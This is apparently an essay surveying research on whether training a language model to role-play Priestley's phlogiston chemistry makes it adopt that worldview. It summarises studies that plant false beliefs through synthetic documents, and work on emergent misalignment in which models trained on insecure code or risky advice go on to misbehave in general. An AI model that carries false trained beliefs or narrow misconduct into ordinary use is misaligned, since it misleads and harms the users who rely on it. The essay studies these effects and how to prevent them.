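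All of these models have learned the modern view of combustion, because even the earliest training cutoff that Luo and colleagues compared is 1875. To simulate Priestley, they would have to leave out what they learned about oxygen, just as GPT-6-Astra would. A model trained only on text up to 1775 would have far less to learn from. Training only on old books also doesn't teach a model to tell one old decade from another. In *Chronologic*, talkie-1930's answers sounded on average about 13 years later than they should have.

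For conversation, a model that is better at recognising its own mistakes may be more promising. In *Chronologic*, reasoning models shown their own failed answers beside genuine ones picked the genuine answer 71% to 84% of the time. *Chronologic* suggests that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from greater self-awareness rather than from keeping models ignorant. Collingwood, who wanted historians to keep their present thoughts, would probably have agreed. But recognising a bad answer beside a good one is easier than producing the good one, and when a persona talks about an experiment Priestley never made, there is no genuine answer to compare.

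### How far up the four grades

All three methods can now reach the first of the four grades of faithfulness, period vocabulary and manner, as measured by a date-guessing program. But close readers could still tell a fine-tuned model's output from real period prose in 2025, and the best prompted models of 2026 still produce recognisable pastiche.

Prompting has the best results at the second grade, stating recorded opinions. GPT-6-Astra scored 96.1 on the *Chronologic* questions about knowledge and simple inference, while talkie-1930 scored 22.6. But many of those questions have an answer that nobody disputed, such as the title Philip V held before he became king of Spain. The best score was 71.7 on the questions about what a particular kind of writer would have said, which are closer to the task of simulating Priestley. He might be easier to simulate than the obscure authors in the test,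 because a model was probably trained on his books and many texts about them. Fine-tuning has reached this grade only in part, and period-only models still recall too little to reach it reliably.

None of the methods has yet reached the third grade, inference to new cases, for a theory that people no longer hold. Only 78 of the 866 *Chronologic* questions test inference, and they come largely from old textbooks on subjects such as mathematics, grammar and engineering. In one from 1895, the task is to find the force on a ten-inch handle that will move the saddle of a lathe that weighs five hundredweight. An engineer today would get the same answer, 13.36 pounds, by the same method, so a model can answer perfectly without reasoning from any principle since found to be false.

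The Olympics questions and the Metaculus forecasts test inference more directly, but they only require the model to ignore a fact, such as the pandemic, and otherwise reason as usual. To answer as Priestley, a model also has to replace the rules it reasons with, treating metals as compounds and burning as a loss of phlogiston. Success at forgetting events doesn't show that a model can do this, though failure is a bad sign. None of these studies tests the fourth grade, response to contrary evidence, which would require giving a persona a surprising result and checking which beliefs it revises.

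Inference within an old theory has been neglected partly because it is harder to test. A program can date thousands of passages in an afternoon, and a researcher can check a recalled fact against an encyclopedia, but judging an inference requires someone who knows the theory well enough to say what follows from it, or a record of what a believer concluded at the time. Beri-beri would be a good place to start, since Underwood and colleagues already have a period passage about it and have tested whether a model's answer about the disease sounds right for 1914. A harder test would be to ask the model what a ship's doctor who blames a fungus should inspect first when the crew falls ill. He would presumably look for damp and mould in the rice store, while a modern doctor would ask whether the rice was polished, because polishing removes the vitamin that prevents the disease.

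## Belief, acceptance and pretence: what would count as adopting the worldview

A model that tells the ship's doctor to look for mould in the rice store has reasoned correctly from a theory that doctors gave up long ago. This doesn't show whether the model itself now treats it as true that a fungus causes beri-beri. People often reason from claims they don't believe, and philosophers have several names for doing so. A historian who edits Priestley's papers, for example, may think in terms of phlogiston throughout her working day. Hardly anyone would say that she believes in phlogiston, but it isn't easy to explain why not.

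### At the historian's desk

Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, lists six tendencies to expect in someone who believes a claim. She will say yes if asked whether it is true, feel that it is true when she considers it, believe what she thinks follows from it, use it as a premise, be surprised to learn that it is false, and act in ways that would make sense if it were true. By mid-morning the historian shows several of these tendencies. She immediately says yes when a colleague asks whether charcoal is rich in phlogiston, and she uses that claim to work out what Priestley will try next.

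The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen would have said that she *accepts* the claim. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), he defined acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise "for deciding what to do or think in a particular context", whether or not it feels true. A defence lawyer can accept in this sense that her client is innocent. Acceptance, unlike belief, is voluntary, so one test is whether a person can drop the claim at will. The historian can choose to stop using phlogiston as a premise, but she can't choose to stop believing that candles take up oxygen.

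According to Alston, someone who accepts a claim can show every sign of believing it except the feeling that it is true, though with somewhat less confidence. So little that the historian says or does at work need reveal whether she believes a claim or only accepts it. A tester has to ask how the claim feels to her or watch what she does elsewhere. Asking is not much use with a language model, because it can describe a feeling convincingly whatever is going on inside it. The tester therefore has to watch what the model does outside the context in which it had a reason to use the claim.

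The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen used "acceptance" for something more demanding. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), a scientist who accepts a theory believes that it is right about everything observable and commits herself to working with its concepts, but need not believe what it says about things nobody can observe. One test is to ask for a prediction with something at stake. If the historian had to bet on what would collect in a dry vessel when lead calx turns to lead in inflammable air, she would bet on water, so she accepts phlogiston theory in Cohen's sense but not in van Fraassen's. Someone who always bet with the theory but wouldn't say whether phlogiston exists would accept it in both senses without believing it.

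*Supposition* is briefer. The historian might say "suppose phlogiston has weight", work out what follows, and then drop the idea. We can test whether she is only supposing by asking her to assert her conclusion without the "if". She will refuse, because she claims only that the conclusion follows from the supposition.

In *pretence*, a person behaves as if something were true, often for an audience. Suppose the historian plays Priestley at a museum and tells visitors that a sprig of mint will restore the air. If a charcoal brazier starts making them drowsy, she opens the windows. People usually stop pretending when the stakes rise, whereas someone who believed the claim would act on it and bring more mint.

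*Understanding* requires the least commitment, as Kuhn's bilingual historian showed. A tester can distinguish understanding from belief by asking the historian to explain both Priestley's chemistry and Lavoisier's and then say which she would rely on.

These tests can give different results. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* compares believing something to being hot-tempered, which is just a matter of fitting a stereotype made up of many dispositions. On that view, someone can partly fit the stereotype of a believer, and there is then no further fact about whether she really believes. That seems the right way to describe some people who have spent a long time with a belief they did not start out with.

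### Quarantine, and how it fails

In *Simulating Minds* (2006), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that people often predict one another by simulation. To guess what a friend will order in a restaurant, a person pretends to have the friend's tastes and beliefs, uses her own decision-making to choose a dish, and attributes that choice to the friend instead of acting on it. This works only if she keeps out any beliefs of her own that the friend doesn't share. Goldman called this *quarantine* and thought people are often bad at it.

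The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber (1989) paid people to predict how others had forecast the earnings of real companies. The predictors knew the companies' actual earnings, which the forecasters had not known. The predictors would have made more money by ignoring this knowledge, but they couldn't fully do so. Li and colleagues found the same fault in language models told to forget everything after 2022.

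Quarantine can fail even in much simpler tasks. Boaz Keysar and colleagues (2003) had people hide a roll of tape in a bag and then take instructions from someone who didn't know what was in it. When that person asked them to move "the tape", meaning a cassette in plain view, most tried at least once to move the bag.

Goldman wrote mostly about leaks like these, which produce anachronism. A 1986 experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues comes closer to adoption, because the pretence leaks into the person. Participants watched an experimenter fill two bottles with sugar, then labelled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide" themselves. They knew that both held sugar, but they were less willing to consume any from the bottle labelled cyanide. That reluctance is one sign of believing the bottle held poison, though they presumably showed none of the others.

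A prompted persona disappears when the prompt is removed, whereas no historian can so completely set aside a worldview she has been studying. After fine-tuning, the same weights have to produce both Priestley and the chemistry tutor. The model must then learn to keep the two apart, and the training may not reward it for doing so.

### People who lived with a belief

In the 1980s the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann joined several groups of practising magicians and witches in and around London, mostly educated people with ordinary jobs. As she describes in *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (1989), most of them began by performing rituals, recording their dreams and learning the meanings of tarot cards, without first deciding that magic works. Gradually they noticed more events that a ritual might explain, and the explanations came to seem natural. Luhrmann called this *interpretive drift*, a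 slow and often unnoticed change in how people interpret events. Arguments for magic tended to come later, and a magician who met a sceptic might retreat to saying that magic was all a metaphor.

Luhrmann followed the same training and began to have some of the same experiences. One morning she woke and saw six druids outside her window. But she had a professional reason not to assert that rituals affect the physical world, and she didn't. Her study shows that regular practice can come before belief and seem to produce it. It can't show how often this happens, because people who join a coven may be more inclined than most to believe, and she had no comparison group.

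A model with fixed weights can't drift like this from one conversation to the next. Fine-tuning on hundreds of answers in Priestley's voice is a closer parallel, since it changes how a model handles new cases. But the magicians also found apparent confirmation in their daily lives, which a set of written answers doesn't provide. An AI agent that kept notes and reread them might find such confirmation.

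E. E. Evans-Pritchard, another anthropologist, lived in the late 1920s among the Azande of central Africa, who settled important questions by giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), he says that he kept a supply of the poison for his household and neighbours, ran his affairs by the oracle's verdicts, and found this as satisfactory a method as any other he knew. He also states in the book that witches, as the Azande conceive of them, cannot exist.

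By Cohen's definition he accepted the oracle without believing in it, but the "particular context" had become his entire domestic life. He later doubted how separate acceptance and belief had been, writing in reflections printed in a 1976 edition that someone who must act as though he believed "ends in believing, or half-believing as one acts". This is one man's memory from decades afterwards, so it is weak evidence about how common the effect is, but it suggests that acceptance is safest when it has clear limits. Answering as Priestley only inside a marked lesson gives a model such limits, which it would lack if it used his chemistry to run a greenhouse.

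E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes (1978) gave people an ambiguous description of a man and asked them to describe him to a listener who supposedly liked or disliked him. The speakers adjusted their descriptions to suit the listener. Later, their own memories and opinions of the man had shifted toward what they had said, an effect psychologists call "saying is believing".

Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues (2008) found that the effect depends on why people slant the message. When speakers did it to earn a reward or to be entertaining, their memories of the man did not change to match. The speakers who changed their minds seem to have wanted to reach a common view of him with their listener. An actor or historian speaking as Priestley has no such aim, and this may be why people in these jobs are not known for adopting the views they voice.

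It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a model. Saying something doesn't change a model's weights, so the simplest version of the effect can't occur. Fine-tuning does change them, and whether the model then treats the trained statements as true or as part of a role may depend on what the examples suggest about why someone is making those statements.

The last case concerns people who moved from an intuitive view to a scientific one. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) asked 150 students to judge 200 scientific statements as quickly as they could. Some statements, such as "the moon goes round the earth", fitted both science and untrained intuition, while others, such as "the earth goes round the sun", fitted only the science. In all ten fields tested, the students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition conflicted. They had learned the science years before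 and would have said sincerely that they believed it, but their old intuitions remained and still interfered with their judgements.

A slower answer does not show that a student believes the false theory, and a trace of phlogiston in a model's activations would not show that the model has adopted it either. The order of learning also matters when applying this result to models. The students learned the false theory first, whereas a model that researchers fine-tune to play Priestley has already learned modern chemistry. If the model resembles the students, it will retain modern chemistry even after learning to answer in terms of phlogiston.

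### Whose belief would it be?

Luhrmann's magicians each had one mind, but when a model answers as Priestley, at least three things could hold the beliefs it expresses: the persona, the default assistant (the character that answers when nobody has asked for another), and the underlying network that produces both.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the network as a simulator without beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, although its characters can appear to have all of these. Nor is the network committed to a single character. They compare it to someone playing twenty questions without having chosen an object. Each answer is consistent with the earlier ones, but if the user regenerates the last reply, the model may reveal a different object. They include the default assistant in this account, since a dialogue agent is "role-play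 all the way down". If they are right, we can ask whether characters who believe in phlogiston have become more likely to appear, but it makes no sense to ask whether the network itself has come to believe in it.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the network to an author. It learns to portray many characters in pretraining, and later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's beliefs, as we do with characters in a novel, but they are wary of attributing beliefs to the network itself.

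The comparison helps because authors and characters can be wrong separately. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have intended the mistake, or may have believed the claim. A model's Priestley is supposed to be wrong in the first way. If the default assistant started to talk about phlogiston as real, it could be wrong in either way. A tester could find out which by having the model write something else, such as a lecture by a chemist in a novel set today or an encyclopedia entry on rust. If these are still correct, the model has changed how it portrays one character, the assistant. If the chemist in the novel believes in phlogiston too, the author has changed.

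Some evidence suggests that training one character affects others. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a transcript in which a user flips a coin and will pose a harmless dice problem if it lands heads, or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. They had the model continue the user's words rather than reply as the assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while the model before assistant training showed no such preference across many similar cases. This shows that a preference can carry over from the assistant to another character, though it doesn't show whether a belief can.

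A model's assistant character can also be present while it plays a role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes steering Google's Gemma 2 away from this character by altering the model's activations as it runs. When told to act as a judge, the unaltered model introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI that emulates a judge, while the steered model said, "I am Judgement." The assistant character may likewise be present when a simulated Priestley keeps apologising for phlogiston.

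The philosopher David Chalmers gives the persona and the assistant more credit, calling them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it believes it, whether or not it has a mind. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. He attributes a language model's quasi-beliefs to the thread of a particular conversation rather than to the weights or the hardware. In a comment on pauldfr's newsletter, the philosopher Simon Goldstein similarly suggests that the search for a single set of beliefs belonging to the model is misguided.

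The sharpest disagreement is over whether Claude role-plays the assistant or has the assistant's beliefs. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* reports an exchange in which Chalmers wrote that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant", meaning that it has the assistant's (quasi-)beliefs. Jack Lindsey, one of the three who proposed the persona selection model, asked what Claude is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. He thought it would be odd to say that Claude realizes Kennedy, and he knew of no good evidence that the two cases work differently inside the network.

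*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* mostly agrees with Chalmers. A model that takes itself to be Kennedy will soon meet evidence against it, such as its own fluency in every common programming language, while one that takes itself to be an AI assistant will find evidence that fits. This is a good argument about identity, but it is weaker when applied to beliefs about chemistry. A model could use the same evidence to work out that it is not Joseph Priestley and still treat it as true that burning candles give off phlogiston, since being able to write Python doesn't contradict phlogiston theory.

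Congdon objects that if a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, they are only predictions that depend heavily on context, not a psychological state. That seems fair when the model plays Priestley only because a prompt tells it to. The objection also suggests looking for beliefs that persist after the prompt is removed, as a sign of adoption. Goldstein and Levinstein would also look inside the network, since they argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions for having representations of the world. *Fictionalism about Personas* holds that personas are only fictional characters and that models needn't have the mental states of the personas they simulate.

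We can ask whether a model has adopted a worldview without settling the dispute over whether it has beliefs. Everyone in that dispute can agree that the default assistant says one thing about rust before training and may say another afterwards. They also largely agree that the model still speaks as some character when no persona has been assigned. A neutral context shows what the assistant treats as true, and the novelist's chemist helps to show whether the change extends beyond the assistant.

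### A definition of adoption

A model has adopted a claim if it relies on the claim outside the role, continues to do so in fresh conversations, and did not do so before. It has adopted a worldview if it also does this with connected claims that were not in its training examples.

The condition *outside the role* excludes everything a persona says in character, however fluently. It follows from Cohen's idea that acceptance belongs to a context, so a historian can accept a claim at her desk without accepting it in her kitchen.

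The word *lasting* excludes a slip that ends with the conversation. Suppose a user tells a model playing Priestley that the role-play is over and asks about rust, and the model replies that iron gives something up to the air. This slip, made outside the role, could harm the user as much as adoption would, but starting a new conversation removes it. Memory features that carry text between conversations make the distinction less clear, since a belief could last for months in a model's notes without any change in its weights.

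The third distinction, between *local* and *spread*, is a matter of degree. A model that says "phlogiston leaves the burning candle" may have learned only the phrase. If it also says that smelted lead contains something from the charcoal, and advises a user on that basis, it has learned some phlogiston chemistry. The table applies all three distinctions to a model that once played Priestley.

| What the model does | Outside the role? | Lasting? | Spread? | Verdict |
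|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a candle by phlogiston when a prompt asks for Priestley | No | No | Across his chemistry | Simulation |
| Explains rust by phlogiston just after the user ends the game | Yes | No | To one new case | Passing slip |
| Repeats one trained sentence about phlogiston in fresh conversations, but gets rust and smelting right | Yes | Yes | No | A claim adopted at most, perhaps only a phrase |
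| Gets rust, smelting and spoiled air wrong in fresh conversations, as Priestley would | Yes | Yes | Across his chemistry | Worldview adopted |

To count as adopting Priestley's worldview, a model has to make the same errors he did. A model that agrees with any false sentence about air, including ones he would have rejected, has only become worse at chemistry.

Training can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Marks and colleagues mention models trained to use archaic names for birds that then gave the number of US states as 38. Their explanation is that the training made it seem likelier that the Assistant lives in the nineteenth century. If a model trained on Priestley's chemistry started answering that George III was on the throne, it would in one sense have gone further than adopting phlogiston. In another sense it might not have adopted anything, because it might simply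 be playing Priestley all the time.

### A model with nothing to protect

A model trained only on text written up to 1775 would probably explain fire, rust and breathing by phlogiston in any conversation. It would meet every part of the definition except the requirement that something has changed, because it never had another view to give up. It would therefore hold a view like Priestley's without having adopted it. Talkie-1930 is in the same position with regard to discoveries made after 1930.

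Shanahan and colleagues describe a milder version, in which a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup might say that France are the champions. They compare this to a person who asserts a falsehood in good faith, but they think the model answers this way because it is playing the part of a knowledgeable person in 2018. On either explanation, the model has kept the only view it had about who the champions are.

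Such a model could still adopt a view foreign to it, because adoption is relative to what a particular model treated as true before. To test for this, researchers could have the 1775 model play an alchemist who thinks lead ripens into gold, or give it Lavoisier's later papers and have it play him, then ask it about metals in a fresh conversation.

### A model that never leaves its role

The opposite problem arises with a model that answers as Priestley whatever anyone asks. It has no conversations outside the role, so the definition seems to have nothing to apply to. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) reports Chalmers's view that a model which never drops a character realizes it instead of role-playing it. If the model always does what the character would do, calling it role-play doesn't help predict or explain what it does. Berger and Dung add that the processing inside could still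 differ from that of a real believer, and that nobody has settled how persistent a character must be before it stops counting as role-play.

Chalmers's answer seems right for a role that is never dropped. The historian who spoke as Priestley to her colleagues, her children and her doctor, and who reached for a sprig of mint in an emergency, would have become a believer by every test except her private feelings. But a speaker can stay in a role without always keeping to its chemistry. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model, when challenged, often retracted one of its persona's false claims while still speaking as the persona.

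A tester can therefore look for gaps in the role even if the model never admits to being anyone but Priestley. The tester can set a task that needs chemistry but was never part of Priestley's life, such as writing a computer program to predict how long a candle will burn in a sealed jar. If the program calculates how much oxygen is left, the model is still using modern chemistry while playing the role. If the program instead calculates how much phlogiston has filled the jar, and the model recommends the same calculation to someone working out how long the air will last in a sealed room, then for that person the model has adopted the theory, even if it still calls itself Priestley.

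## The argument that faithful simulation must change what the model holds true

A careless developer could easily train a model that recommends phlogiston calculations to strangers. One can also argue that a careful developer could not avoid it, because any model that simulated Priestley well enough would have to adopt his chemistry along the way. The argument has four premises:

1. A faithful simulation has to draw the inferences Priestley would have drawn in cases he never met.
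2. To do this reliably, a model has to use the claims of phlogiston theory as working premises.
3. A model handles working premises with the same internal machinery that it uses for what it treats as true.
4. Using that machinery on a claim, or training it on the claim, shifts what the model treats as true outside the role.

If all four are right, no model can simulate Priestley faithfully without some shift toward his chemistry in what it treats as true. A shift too small to alter any answer would not amount to adoption, so a defender of the argument also has to show that the shift is large.

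### Imitating the texts

Priestley left thousands of pages, so perhaps a model only has to imitate them. That seems to be enough for any question his books answer, and for a few similar questions they don't. Priestley explains what candles, animals and rotting meat do to air in much the same way, and a model could extend the pattern to a smouldering rope without having anything like a theory of air.

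This fails for gunpowder, which fires even in spent air. A model could memorise that exception, but a user might then ask about a powder of charcoal and sulphur with no nitre in it. Priestley thought that the nitre supplied something to receive the phlogiston, so he should expect this powder to go out in spent air, as a candle does. A model that had learned only that powders fire in any air would wrongly predict that this one fires too.

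The argument requires only that the model draw Priestley's inferences. A model that gets all such cases right does this even if, as someone could object, it is still imitating him, only more cleverly. The objection does limit the argument to personas that draw inferences. The argument gives no reason to think that a persona that only repeats opinions Priestley wrote down must lead the model to adopt them.

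### Following Carnot without believing in caloric

People often reason from claims they reject. To prove that the square root of two is not a fraction, a mathematician assumes that it is, derives a contradiction, and then discards the assumption. Physicists can also reason from a whole theory they reject.

In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine can get out of heat. He took heat to be *caloric*, a fluid that no process creates or destroys. In his view, a steam engine does work because caloric falls from the hot furnace to the cold condenser, much as water falls over a mill wheel, and all of the caloric reaches the condenser.

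*Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) describes the ideal engine Carnot invented for his proof. A gas expands while touching the hot body, then expands further in isolation and cools. It contracts while touching the cold body, and finally contracts in isolation until it is hot again. The engine can also run backwards, using work to lift caloric from the cold body to the hot one.

Suppose that Carnot's engine gets 4 units of work from a certain fall of caloric, and that a better engine gets 5 from the same fall. If the better engine drives Carnot's backwards, 4 units of work lift all the caloric back to the hot body, so one unit is left over and nothing else has changed. Repeating this would give unlimited work. Carnot thought that was impossible, and concluded that no engine can beat his and that the most work a given amount of heat can produce depends only on the two temperatures.

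Carnot's conclusion is right, but a modern physicist has to reject one of his steps, because some of the heat turns into work and less of it reaches the cold body. If each engine exchanges 100 units of heat with the hot body, the better one might pass 95 to the cold body while Carnot's, running backwards, takes 96 out. The extra work comes from the one unit of heat the cold body has lost, so it has not been created from nothing. To rule out the better engine, the physicist needs the further principle that no engine can turn heat from a single body entirely into work with no other effect.

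Anyone who follows Carnot's own proof has to rely on the conservation of caloric, because the step where "nothing else has changed" fails without it. Physicists can follow the proof without believing that caloric is conserved. So the argument is right that drawing an old theory's inferences means using its claims, but using a claim doesn't require believing it.

A defender can answer that following a proof is easier than producing one. Norton (2022), in *How analogy helped create the new science of thermodynamics*, argues that Carnot's idea of a reversible process contradicts itself, since it requires the gas to be in unchanging equilibrium and also to change. Anything follows logically from a contradiction, so Carnot must have had a sense of which conclusions to draw and which to avoid. A reader can follow the conclusions he drew, but someone simulating him on an engine he never considered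 has to supply that sense themselves. Priestley likewise had to judge when to blame the theory and when to blame the calx. The ability to judge as he did in case after case is closer to a habit than to an assumption made for the duration of a proof, and it is less obvious that people can drop a habit at will.

### Beliefs with a name attached

A chemist can know that iron takes up oxygen when it rusts, and also that *according to Priestley* it gives off phlogiston. The two beliefs don't conflict, because the second has a tag recording whose view it is. A model could perhaps store all of phlogiston theory this way, removing the tags to reason as Priestley and tagging the conclusion as his. Using the same machinery for his reasoning and its own would then do no harm, as long as the tags stayed on the rest of the time.

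Models seem to represent which claims belong to a persona. When Sturgeon and colleagues gave a model a historical persona, a truth probe's scores fell less for false statements the persona would have endorsed than for false statements he would have rejected. Models also tend to treat claims in a prompt as coming from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put invented facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked it questions that depended on them. They counted the model as believing a fact only if it used the fact without attributing it to the prompt. On simple questions, it did so 9% of the time. They also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they favour. Words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when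 it contained none.

But further training can remove the tags. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned the model on documents about many invented facts, each document preceded by its fact in the same kind of prompt, then tested it on facts not used in training. The rate of belief rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, and words for falsehood became about as rare as they were for true facts. The model still abandoned these new beliefs under pushback more often than beliefs trained directly into a model, and it held them only while the prompt supplied them. The result shows that models learn indexing, so a developer can't assume that it will survive further training.

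The best evidence that role-play uses a model's ordinary representation of truth comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They searched the activations of Google's Gemma 3 for a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones on basic questions about science and about the model itself. To make sure the direction didn't just track what the model was about to say, they chose one that still worked when the model was prompted to give wrong answers for "opposite day".

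They then gave the model a prewritten conversation in which it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. On questions about chakras, the activations for right and wrong answers swapped, so that the wrong ones looked factual. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero, but on general factual questions it fell only from 99% to 95%. In a separate script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the activations switched back and forth with the speaker. The activations barely changed after an openly fictional story about a civilisation inside the sun.

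So the premise about shared machinery looks roughly right, at least for roles that a model plays in conversation. While the model speaks for a character, the activations that usually mark a claim as factual can mark the character's claims as factual. This switching suggests that the role determines which claims are marked. Lampinen and colleagues hold a similar view, that the changes come from role-play and not from a deeper change in what the model knows. A defender of the argument can accept this and say that the problem arises when training changes the machinery itself.

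### Warnings on the training text

Prompting alone can't do this, because it leaves the weights as they were. Even within the conversation, its hold is weak. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wrote system prompts to persuade a model of false facts. The model used the facts in its work but often gave them up when challenged. If using a claim could make a model adopt it, this is where one would expect to see the first signs. (A developer who later trained on such conversations would turn use into training.)

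Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so teaching a model what Priestley thought might also teach it that he was right. The obvious precaution is to warn the model that the text is false. A human reader who sees "everything below is false" at the top of a page can learn the page's contents without believing them.

Slocum and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of synthetic documents, such as news stories and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as fact. Without a warning, the model usually came to believe the claim. The researchers then added a notice at the top of every document saying that somebody had inserted the document to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both notices reduced belief in blatant falsehoods, such as a law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, but made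 little or no difference to belief in more plausible ones, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether it could trust the documents, it easily identified the warning.

If the same held for phlogiston, a warning would protect the model's beliefs about candles better than its beliefs about drying paint or smelted lead. Those less familiar claims are the ones that would show whether the model had adopted the worldview or only its best-known claims.

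Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, got a similar result with Qwen3-8B. He trained it on about 10,000 documents claiming that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and on a similar set about an invented dentist. Each document had strongly worded notices before and after it saying that the content was untrue. The trained models rejected the Sheeran claim in 22% of their answers, exactly as often as models trained without the notices. They never rejected the claims about the dentist. Across all his tests, including two sets of other invented subjects, models trained with the notices recognised the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

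Penman then tried changing the learning instead of the text. During training, an algorithm calculates how much to adjust each weight, and he built a small network that edits these adjustments. He trained this network to make the model answer as it would if a prompt had told it the documents were fictional, then used it on documents new to the network. Models trained this way identified the claims as fictional about 91% of the time, without any notices.

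One version of the training documents attributed the claims to a safety test by the research group Redwood Research. The model trained on this version rejected the Sheeran claim 99% of the time and the dentist claim 90% of the time. It often named the source when asked whether the dentist was real, but never did so on neutral questions. This is very close to an indexed belief, since the model had learned what the documents claimed and where the claims came from without treating them as true. Penman has shown this in only one small model, but that is enough to refute the idea that training on a false claim must make a model believe it.

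Warnings seem to work when the model's own answer contains them. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, fine-tuned four models on 1,611 false claims, each paired with a correction, mixed into a much larger set of true answers. On average, the models' rejection rate for 200 other false claims rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. These models were trained to write corrections, whereas Slocum and colleagues' model was trained to write the falsehoods themselves, with a warning only as an introduction. Raza and colleagues' method is therefore little use for simulating Priestley, because a persona that corrects every claim it makes is not a faithful simulation.

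### Sources and dates

Labelling a text with its author or date might work better than warning that it is false, since a historian could truthfully add such a label to everything Priestley wrote. The evidence on whether sources matter is mixed. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) first trained a model on text with one tag for reliable statements and another for unreliable ones. In later training, the model absorbed more from new statements with the reliable tag. Slocum and colleagues, however, found that it made no difference whether their documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Perhaps a label matters mainly when the model has already learned that it helps predict other text.

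*Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) suggests a reason why dates could fail in the same way. A year label helps a model predict text much more when the training data mixes years than when it is in chronological order. If every document in a stretch of training comes from 1775, the label can't help the model distinguish between them, whereas in a mixture it helps the model predict whether a text will discuss phlogiston or oxygen. Someone fine-tuning a model on Priestley might therefore do well to include modern chemistry texts labeled by year.

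This is a guess about what a model believes, based on a study of what it predicts. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), which put web addresses in front of training documents, has the same limitation. It found that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents by source, but it measured how efficiently the model learned, not what the model came to treat as true.

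### Playing a part during training

The most effective label that Slocum and colleagues tried was an instruction to pretend. They replaced the documents with sample conversations, each beginning with a system prompt that stated the false facts, identified them as false, and told the model to act as if they were true. After training, they removed the prompt and questioned the model normally. It did not believe the false facts, whether blatant or plausible. A plain warning in conversations had prevented belief only in the blatant ones, and the instruction to pretend worked less fully when placed at the top of documents. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed something like the model's capacity for role-play without changing its usual truthful character.

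Fine-tuning a model on Priestley's answers, with a prompt telling it to be Priestley, looks much more like this than like training on false news stories. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that that kind of fine-tuning changed little of what their models represented as true, though character training changed more.

Research on bad behaviour suggests the same thing. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, almost completely prevented this wider change by telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" and dropping the instruction afterwards. Wichers and colleagues, in a different 2025 paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the method works better when the instruction by itself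 brings out the unwanted behaviour more strongly. This is probably because a model that already behaves that way when told to has less to learn, so training changes it less.

That explanation also makes the result less reassuring. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, the false facts were in the system prompt, so the model could read them there and had little need to store them in its weights. The experiment shows that a model can practise pretending without coming to believe the pretence, but not that it can learn a theory while pretending and still not believe it. A user who wants a simulated Priestley to handle new cases well may need the model to learn the theory in this way, since no prompt is likely to contain everything that guided Priestley's judgement.

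O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They invented a special "quarantine" token and trained a model on documents about AI systems that misbehave when the token is present and behave well otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky medical, financial and sporting advice under a prompt containing the token, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without this preparation. Other kinds of misbehaviour fell from 41% to 17%. So the quarantine held back much of what the model had learned, but not all of it. The method did not work reliably in a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and ordinary inoculation prompting did better.

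When O'Brien and colleagues wrote the risky advice in German or Shakespearean prose, the style carried over to other conversations more easily than the bad advice, which became rarer. A chemistry tutor trained on Priestley might similarly start to sound like an eighteenth-century clergyman while still explaining rust correctly, which would be odd but wouldn't mean it had adopted his worldview.

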